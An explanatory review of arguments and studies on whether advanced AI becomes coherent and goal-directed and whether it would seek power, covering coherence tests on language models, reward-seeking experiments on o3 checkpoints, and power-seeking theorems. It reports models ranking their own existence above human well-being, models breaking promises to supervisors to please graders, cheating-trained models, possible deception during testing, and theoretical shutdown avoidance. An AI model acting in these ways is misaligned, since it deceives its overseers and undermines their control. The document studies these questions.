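Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if an AI satisfied all the axioms of expected utility theory, people would still know little about its goals. The theory limits how preferences can fit together but puts almost no limits on what they are about.

Bales describes a utility function that adds 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. More computers could always help an AI with this function win more games. But an AI whose only goal is to win its current game within the next hour would be just as coherent, and would have no use for a computer that arrived next week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many existing programs, such as theorem provers, stop when they find an answer or run out of time, and have no preference for carrying on.

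The natural reply is to add evidence about which goals AI systems are likely to have. *Math for AI safety* notes that the dominant way of training AI agents is reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so encodes an objective explicitly. Bales suggests that AI systems may also tend to have fairly simple utility functions, which are easier to compute with. Both are reasonable starting points, but they are claims about training and design, and the theorem doesn't support either. Training a system on an objective also doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it. *Math for AI safety* says a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without one, the argument still depends on how much control training gives developers, which is disputed between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and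 Soares.

### How strong is the pressure?

In defending coherence arguments, Grace claims only that AI systems face pressure to become coherent. Incoherent agents may have a reason to reform themselves, their makers may have a reason to reform them, and coherent rivals may outcompete them. Whether AI systems ever become coherent, and how soon, depends on how strong this pressure is and what opposes it.

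Humans have been under similar pressure for hundreds of thousands of years, and Grace notes that they still fail a test called the Allais paradox. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In each case, 89 per cent of the outcome is the same whichever option they take, which leaves a choice between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. The independence axiom therefore requires the same answer both times. Grace adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution ages, so AI might change faster than humans have.

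An agent that tries to make its preferences coherent can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successes, but doesn't know.

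Grace also argues that different pressures may lead to different kinds of goal-directedness. These range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also opens the windows, to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep a room at exactly 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Only systems towards the mining-empire end of this range have much reason to control everything. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents". One example is a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of fixed reflexes, each triggered by a particular situation. It could be very useful, but nothing in it would lead it to look for new ways to get a tidy house or to make itself more coherent.

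### What developers want to build

Another argument for goal-directed AI is economic and doesn't depend on the theorem. Customers want to hand over an objective and get back a finished result. As Grace explains, an AI without goals might do almost all of the same thinking, but a person would have to keep working out what to ask it next, which an agent does for itself.

Long tasks require some coherence. If an agent is organising a conference and keeps switching between two venues because it weighs price against location differently each day, the conference will never happen. Companies already sell agents that can operate a computer for their users, so there is demand for this sort of AI.

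Grace argues, however, that customers have a reason to avoid utility maximisers if these tend to produce terrible results whenever their goals are slightly wrong. Employers, for example, often prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. Grace imagines an AI that plans and forecasts to make Walmart more profitable but would never invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't how someone in the job behaves. The market could still produce more goal-directedness than is good for society, since some of the damage would fall on people who never bought the product.

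The economic argument gives stronger evidence than the theorem does that advanced AI will pursue goals at all. But it is mainly evidence that AI will stick to a goal until a job is finished, and an AI can do that without caring what happens after the job or outside it.

### Which version does the risk argument need?

Critics have refuted the claim that any sufficiently capable AI must become an expected utility maximiser, but a weaker claim still holds. As AI improves, developers and competition will tend to remove inconsistencies that hurt performance, especially in situations that arise often, and many systems will pursue objectives through long, complicated tasks.

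An argument for catastrophe requires a very capable AI whose goals concern the wider world and are hard to satisfy, and which keeps pursuing them outside its assigned tasks, even when people try to stop it. The AI doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser. A dictator who fails the Allais test of consistent choice can still conquer a neighbouring country, and Grace thinks humans already resemble utility maximisers closely enough to be alarming. If an AI has such goals, greater coherence will make it more effective at achieving them, but whether it has them depends on how people build and train it.

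## Are AI systems becoming more coherent as they improve?

Researchers have started to test language models for coherence directly, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that bigger models are more coherent, and others that size makes little difference or even hurts. Part of the reason is that "coherent" has at least four meanings in these discussions:

- Consistent preferences: the system's choices fit together into one ranking. This is the sense used in the coherence theorems.
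- Repeatable errors: when the system gets something wrong, it gets it wrong the same way every time.
- Sustained work: the system can keep a long task on track until it is finished.
- One overall goal: whatever the system is doing, it is serving the same end.

A person can easily have one of these without the others. A pharmacist who always misreads the same abbreviation makes repeatable errors, but misreading it isn't her goal. A novelist can work on one book for ten years and still be unable to rank restaurants consistently.

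The argument for catastrophe depends mainly on AI systems being able to sustain work and keep the same goal from one task to the next. The most detailed experiments on coherence have instead measured how consistent the systems' preferences are and how repeatable their errors are.

### Do the preferences form one ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. In one outcome, you receive a pet parrot, and in another, AIs gain the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

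They then took outcomes three at a time and looked for cycles like the one a money pump exploits. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, and in the largest it was below 1 per cent.

The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. To allow for a model that wavers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

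P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the parrot's average utility is 1 point higher than the alternative's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. The formula matched the choices of larger models better, which means their preferences were closer to a single ranking.

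This is good evidence that one kind of consistency grows with scale. But the prompts required an answer, so a model could not do what Thornley's chooser does with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and decline to compare two outcomes. The answers are also only stated preferences, which a model might never act on.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, thought that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers proved too little, so they designed a harder test. If you prefer A to B, you should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, a model that chooses a decent generator over a week's holiday should also choose an excellent generator over the same holiday.

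The team took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, which made a ladder with seven rungs. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders that needed revision, a second model checked the order of the rungs, and 100 of 146 ladders survived. The researchers then set every rung against the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, one per rung. They should never fall as the rungs get better:

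p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model's strict monotonicity score is the percentage of its 3,000 sets of win rates that pass. The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. The table gives the scores of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, a model thinks the question through in writing before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
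|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, including every size of GPT-5.4. This fits the study Andrews describes, in which language models violated the utility axioms less when they reasoned for longer. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama-3.1-8B, a very small model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, might leave the small model with more coherent values than the larger one. This possibility makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

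A score of 59.5 per cent is better than it sounds, because all six steps in a set of win rates must go the right way for the set to count, and a single different answer out of 20 can make a step go the wrong way. If each step had the same independent chance of going the right way, a chance of about 92 per cent would produce this score. When the researchers showed models two rungs of the same ladder side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

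The high scores also need careful interpretation, because a model passes even if its win rates don't change at all along the ladder. A model that prefers the holiday to every generator gets full marks without having to tell the generators apart. Opus 4.6's win rates were nearly flat on average, and a statistical test found a clear upward or downward trend in only 58 per cent of its results with reasoning on, the lowest share of any configuration. Reasoning also reduced that share for all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from a firmer preference for one side of the comparison, rather than a better ability to tell the rungs apart.

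The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different kinds of options. Mazeika and colleagues drew their triples from a very mixed list, while neighbouring rungs in the other study are almost the same. Most people can rank a house, a bicycle and a sandwich consistently, but might contradict themselves when ranking seven similar bicycles. Larger models seem to have more consistent preferences among very different outcomes, but nobody has shown that the same is true of their preferences among similar ones.

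AI systems whose preferences are only roughly consistent may still be a cause for concern. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being. An AI that acted on that ranking would be dangerous even if its other preferences were inconsistent.

### Do the errors repeat?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models fail. They reasoned that an AI pursuing the wrong goal would go wrong in the same direction each time, whereas one that was simply a "hot mess" would go wrong differently each time. To measure the difference, they split a model's error into two parts:

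error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers then define

error-incoherence = variance / error

A clock that is always ten minutes fast has an error-incoherence of 0. A clock that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half has an error-incoherence of 1, because its average is right and all its error is variance. A clock that is 12 minutes fast half the time and correct the other half has an average error of 6 minutes, so its squared bias and variance are both 36 and its error-incoherence is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this split between bias and variance that works on probabilities.

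They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, and generally took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, fixing software bugs and questions about how an AI should behave.

Reasoning length had the clearest effect. On every task, the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so this could just reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less repeatable. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some questions may simply offer more ways to argue at length for different answers, whichever model is answering.

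Model size had mixed effects that depended on task difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. The remaining errors became more repeatable with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they stayed about as repeatable or became less so, though that trend was noisy.

In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small models to copy an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But the training data contained only steps towards the correct objective, so the experiment can't show which objective a model would learn from training data that fit several.

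Variance can also decrease. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget helped most of them slightly. Averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, because it can't repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results.

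Hägele and colleagues conclude in their blog post about the paper that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What the critics said

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay from February 2026, criticised both the measure and the conclusion drawn from it. (The "Hot Mess" research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.) The critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1, the highest possible value, yet it hardly ever makes a significant error. Its high score would be no reassurance if its goals were contrary to yours. The measure also counts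 a rock as perfectly coherent, because a rock does the same thing every time.

The example works because error-incoherence is a ratio that describes the makeup of a model's errors, not how many it makes. Hägele and colleagues say this, and they chose a ratio to compare models with very different error rates. Being "more incoherent" in this sense doesn't imply that a model is less able to pursue a goal.

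The critic also objected that the paper leaves out deception. An AI that hid its real aims during testing would give the answers its testers wanted, apart from some random slips, so it would look friendly and a little erratic while being tested. A commenter also objected that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors varies its moves unpredictably, and the measure could treat this as noise.

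A co-author replied in the comments and accepted several of these points. The co-author said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that the paper had not studied how few errors models make or whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. The second omission matters a lot because an AI could pick up a different bad goal on each run and pursue it steadily until the run ended. Its errors would vary from run to run, so it would score as incoherent, but any single run could be dangerous. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

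The critic argued less successfully that the paper misreported its own results on model size. The essay originally said that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment, but the critic corrected this after a commenter pointed to several comparisons that showed the opposite or no clear pattern.

The same commenter gave the best defence of the project. Many arguments for catastrophe assume that a capable AI will be very good at achieving goals in general, but that training will only loosely fix which goal it has. Such an AI should fail consistently, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. If capable models fail mostly at random, that counts against the assumption. The commenter thought a well-calibrated version of the paper would call its results "extremely weak evidence" on this question, which seems about right. The critic replied that bias and variance should both shrink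 as models improve, and that an AI could be deceptive whichever one shrinks faster.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that it moves from state to state as it produces text, and almost no possible dynamical systems steadily optimise a fixed goal. The critic replies that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training easily produces ones that do. Developers don't pick systems at random. The argument shows that somebody has to work to make an AI pursue a goal reliably, and AI companies are doing that work.

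Another passage in the paper makes its findings less reassuring. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Their test questions had clear right answers, so the second gap was negligible. Where developers reward the wrong thing, however, Hägele and colleagues expect that gap to dominate eventually, because greater capability removes the other kinds of error but not this one.

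### Long tasks and grand plans

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* was baffled that anyone could think AI was becoming less coherent when the whole industry is competing to build agents that stay on track for longer. The commenter was thinking of coherence as the ability to sustain work, and Hägele and colleagues themselves cite research showing that larger models get better at long tasks.

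Error-incoherence can rise while variance falls. Suppose an older model has a total error of 50 on some tasks, half of it variance, and a newer model has a total error of 10, of which 8 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, but variance has fallen from 25 to 8. It is harder to predict how the newer model will fail, but it fails much less.

Small gains in reliability make a big difference over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can do better still. Of the improvements developers are deliberately pursuing, reliability over long tasks is the most relevant to the risk argument, because an AI that loses track of what it is doing after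 an hour can't carry out a plan that takes a month.

An AI can finish a month-long plan without having one overall goal. Another commenter observed that people get better at whatever they take up without all their projects serving a single larger one. The same commenter thought that Google was less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is obviously more capable. Its parts fit together less well, and their overall purpose is harder to state.

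A survey in Hägele and colleagues' paper found the same pattern. One group of people ranked animals, famous humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group generally seemed less coherent to the second. But as another commenter noted, the survey's questions conflated having a single fixed goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat has one fixed goal and doesn't undermine itself, while Google has many goals but doesn't necessarily undermine itself either.

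Having many aims does not make something safe either. The commenter who brought up Google pointed out that a human is harder to sum up by a single goal than a nematode worm is, but orcas would be much better off living next to the worm. A capable AI with many aims could still displace people. Predicting what it would do with the world afterwards would be harder, and so would arguing that every such AI reaches the same end state.

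### What does training select for?

Tests on finished models show what training has produced so far. To judge where it is heading, it helps to know which traits training makes more common. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever goes along with high reward, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where each variant multiplies in proportion to its success, the equation is

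change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the attempt's reward, w̄ is the average reward and Cov is the covariance. Suppose half of a model's attempts include double-checking, and these earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of attempts that include double-checking rises by 10 percentage points, to 60 per cent.

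The formula doesn't require a trait to cause the reward in order to spread. In one simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reward depended on the quality of an action, and the trait spread because it tended to accompany quality. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the trait became less common. So if steady pursuit of a goal tends to accompany high reward, training will spread it, along with any other traits that accompany high reward.

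Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about these pressures that have so far been mostly verbal. The paper also checks the framework against real training runs.

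In one of those verbal arguments, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context, because training reinforces a widely useful way of thinking in more situations than a narrow one. The obvious candidate is reward, because a model that has learned to work out what will score well can do so in any training environment. An AI that seeks reward only as a means to some hidden long-term end also has to reason about when to stop seeking it, and that extra reasoning may fade if training never uses it.

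*Physics of RL* puts part of this into a toy mathematical model. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to displace habits that earn reward without aiming at it. With enough variety, reward-seeking takes over even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in real models. The difficulty is that a model trying to please its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) behaves just like a model trying to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. So the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader likes double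 quotation marks in code and users like single ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. They then calculated

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader likes them and users don't) − (rate when users like them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers first tried it on models they had trained to please one party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time.

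They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different points in a training run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on. Their choices between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In another test, with higher stakes than the one on quotation marks, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if they said that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

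Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, with versions that other people had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating versions. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders became more common in Claude Fable 5 over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

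*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the rise seen in o3, though the Olmo result doesn't show which difference in training explains the different outcomes.

A model can also learn a steady goal unrelated to graders. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents often pursue such unintended goals in unfamiliar settings, and that researchers lack a principled way to predict which ones from an agent's training history. To look for patterns, they studied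 more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 new environments.

Of all these experiments, the work on o3 comes closest to finding one overall goal, but Højmark and colleagues don't claim to have found one. They treat reward-seeking as specific to particular kinds of situations. A model might think about graders when it writes code, because training has taught it to expect tests there, but go by what seems to please the user in ordinary conversation. Their measurements cover only coding tasks and don't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Those two models could behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

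## Would goal-directed AI seek enough power to displace humanity?

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that if an AI steadily pursued some goal in the outside world, people could predict some of what it would do without knowing the goal. Whether the goal was to cure malaria or count the grains of sand on a beach, the AI would be more likely to succeed if it stayed in existence, kept the same goal, became more intelligent and had better technology and more resources. Bostrom concluded that such means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents", a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Later writers often group these means as forms of power.

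### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's reasons are about what would help an agent, but his conclusion is about what agents will do. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a stronger claim:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
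- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would be useful, but Gallow isn't going to try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. To get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, an argument has to show that power is worth what the agent would have to give up or risk to get it.

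The last claim is about how much power agents would seek. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI that asked for a slightly larger computing budget would be pursuing power, but nobody would call that an existential risk. The risk argument therefore holds only if agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

### A theorem about keeping options open

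*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to formalize the thesis. In a toy version of its argument, an agent can go left, which leads to a single final outcome, A, or right, where it can choose between B, C and D. We don't know what the agent values, so we treat the values of the four outcomes as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. If there were 99 outcomes on the right, the probability would be 99 per cent. If A is the agent being switched off, these are also the probabilities that it avoids shutdown.

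Turner and colleagues get their result without choosing a distribution. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value is on the right. They say that "most" goals favour an option if, for any starting values, at least as many orderings favour it as favour the alternative.

They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

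power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the position, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts perfectly. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it is now, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the toy case, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the position on the left has a power of 0.5 and the one on the right has a power of 0.75, which is the expected highest value of three draws.

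The game Pac-Man has the same structure on a larger scale. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one "game over" screen forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other states. So for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble Pac-Man's real scoring system.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can fully observe. Trained systems rarely meet these conditions, although Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. The theorem also requires the agent to look beyond its next step. If it cares only about that step, and rewards are independent draws, it is as likely to go left as right.

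Even an optimal, far-sighted agent doesn't always go where it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to three final outcomes and another is a shortcut to two of them. The first road gives more power (0.75 against 0.67), but an agent takes it only if it most wants the third outcome, which happens one time in three. They say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their suggestion that such agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture.

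### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports the wrong claim. It shows that agents have a reason to avoid shutdown and keep their options open, but an agent might do that to save the whales. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires an argument that keeping options open means taking them away from humanity, and Turner and colleagues barely offer one. Getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have nobody left to make deals with.

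He also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state in the toy case with Dreamland, where the agent can move freely between ten rooms and count sheep but can never leave. Ten of the 13 final outcomes are now on the left, so by the earlier reasoning the agent goes left about 77 per cent of the time. That reasoning implies that engineers can make AI safer by adding rooms. If it fails because any sensible agent would see that ten ways of counting sheep are much the same, then counting outcomes was never a good way to predict what an agent would do.

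It is hard to treat the 3/4 as a forecast, since the number depends on how finely somebody divides up the outcomes. The common-sense idea behind the theorem holds up better, because an agent that wants to build a railway can't do it from Dreamland, however many rooms there are.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by reshuffling their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the numbers swapped, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder, most reshufflings of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values by shuffling. An AI's values come from its training, which is imperfect but isn't a shuffle either. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad points out that people want to know what will happen given the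 choices designers actually make. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### What follows if goals are random?

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, can care about her actions as well as their outcomes. If she loves calculating digits of pi, she may not want to stop to turn humanity into computer parts. In a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

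One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with uncertain results could lead to outcomes Sia likes or to others she doesn't, so its expected value tends to be middling. An action with a predictable result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. This bias doesn't obviously favour the goals on Bostrom's list, since becoming more intelligent could make Sia's future harder to predict.

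Sia's choices are also biased towards keeping her current desires. She might be able to either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a single third one. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom had already allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

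The remaining bias is towards having more choices later, as in the toy case. Gallow shows that this isn't the same as a desire to survive. Suppose Sia has to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she lives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably pull the trigger.

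Gallow adds that being more likely to do something doesn't make Sia likely to do it. Somebody asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney considers a random agent that maximises expected utility and whose values are equally likely to be assigned to the outcomes in any order. The agent could have any set of values except indifference to everything. It has more power in one position than another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney proves a different result for each of several meanings of "wider".

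| Position X gives more power than Y if | Given the choice, a random agent |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery Y does, and more | is more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery Y does, and more, after someone relabels the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range in every direction after relabelling | is more likely to choose X |

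Relabelling matters because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. In the toy case, the agent can't get A by going right, so neither side's outcomes include all of the other's until we swap A with B.

Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Bostrom's claim about survival. With some idealisation, an agent that survives could do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its destruction, and it usually has other options as well. An agent may also make sacrifices and take risks to gain more power.

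But many positions can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should choose the first option and rule out the disaster, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one wonderful outcome should choose the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3.

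The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence better predicts the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of an AI in a world of many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life. One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with any suggestion, all four have absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power becomes at least partly competitive.

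### Goals from training

Gallow and Tarsney both ask what would follow if an AI's goals were random, but no developer chooses an AI's goals at random. Bales and colleagues note that their own worry about untypical goals also applies to Gallow's reassuring results.

They describe several ways those goals could be dangerous. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as in the boat race where the AI steered in circles to collect points. Even when training rewards the right thing, an AI can learn a goal that causes problems in a different setting. One system learned to gather apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Developers may also build systems to pursue ambitious goals because such systems are useful, or someone might deliberately tell an AI to seek power. None of these possibilities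 depends on what proportion of all conceivable goals would lead an AI to seek power.

Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but asks how bad it would be. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being a threat. To cause a catastrophe on purpose, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Thorstad notes that many standard examples involve very simple systems, and doubts that a model trained on most of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes.

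This is a fair criticism of the examples, but greater capability doesn't by itself correct a goal that training got wrong.

### Knowing a limit and caring about it

Thorstad's evidence includes a small test based on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligence with this sole aim. It suggested sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. Today's language models don't need programmers to spell out every exception to an instruction, which weakens the old picture of an AI that takes instructions too literally.

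But an agent can understand a limit without being moved by it, just as a con artist can understand why fraud is wrong. Bostrom makes a similar point using the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He adds that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, since even an agent that moral beliefs could move might have other desires strong enough to override them.

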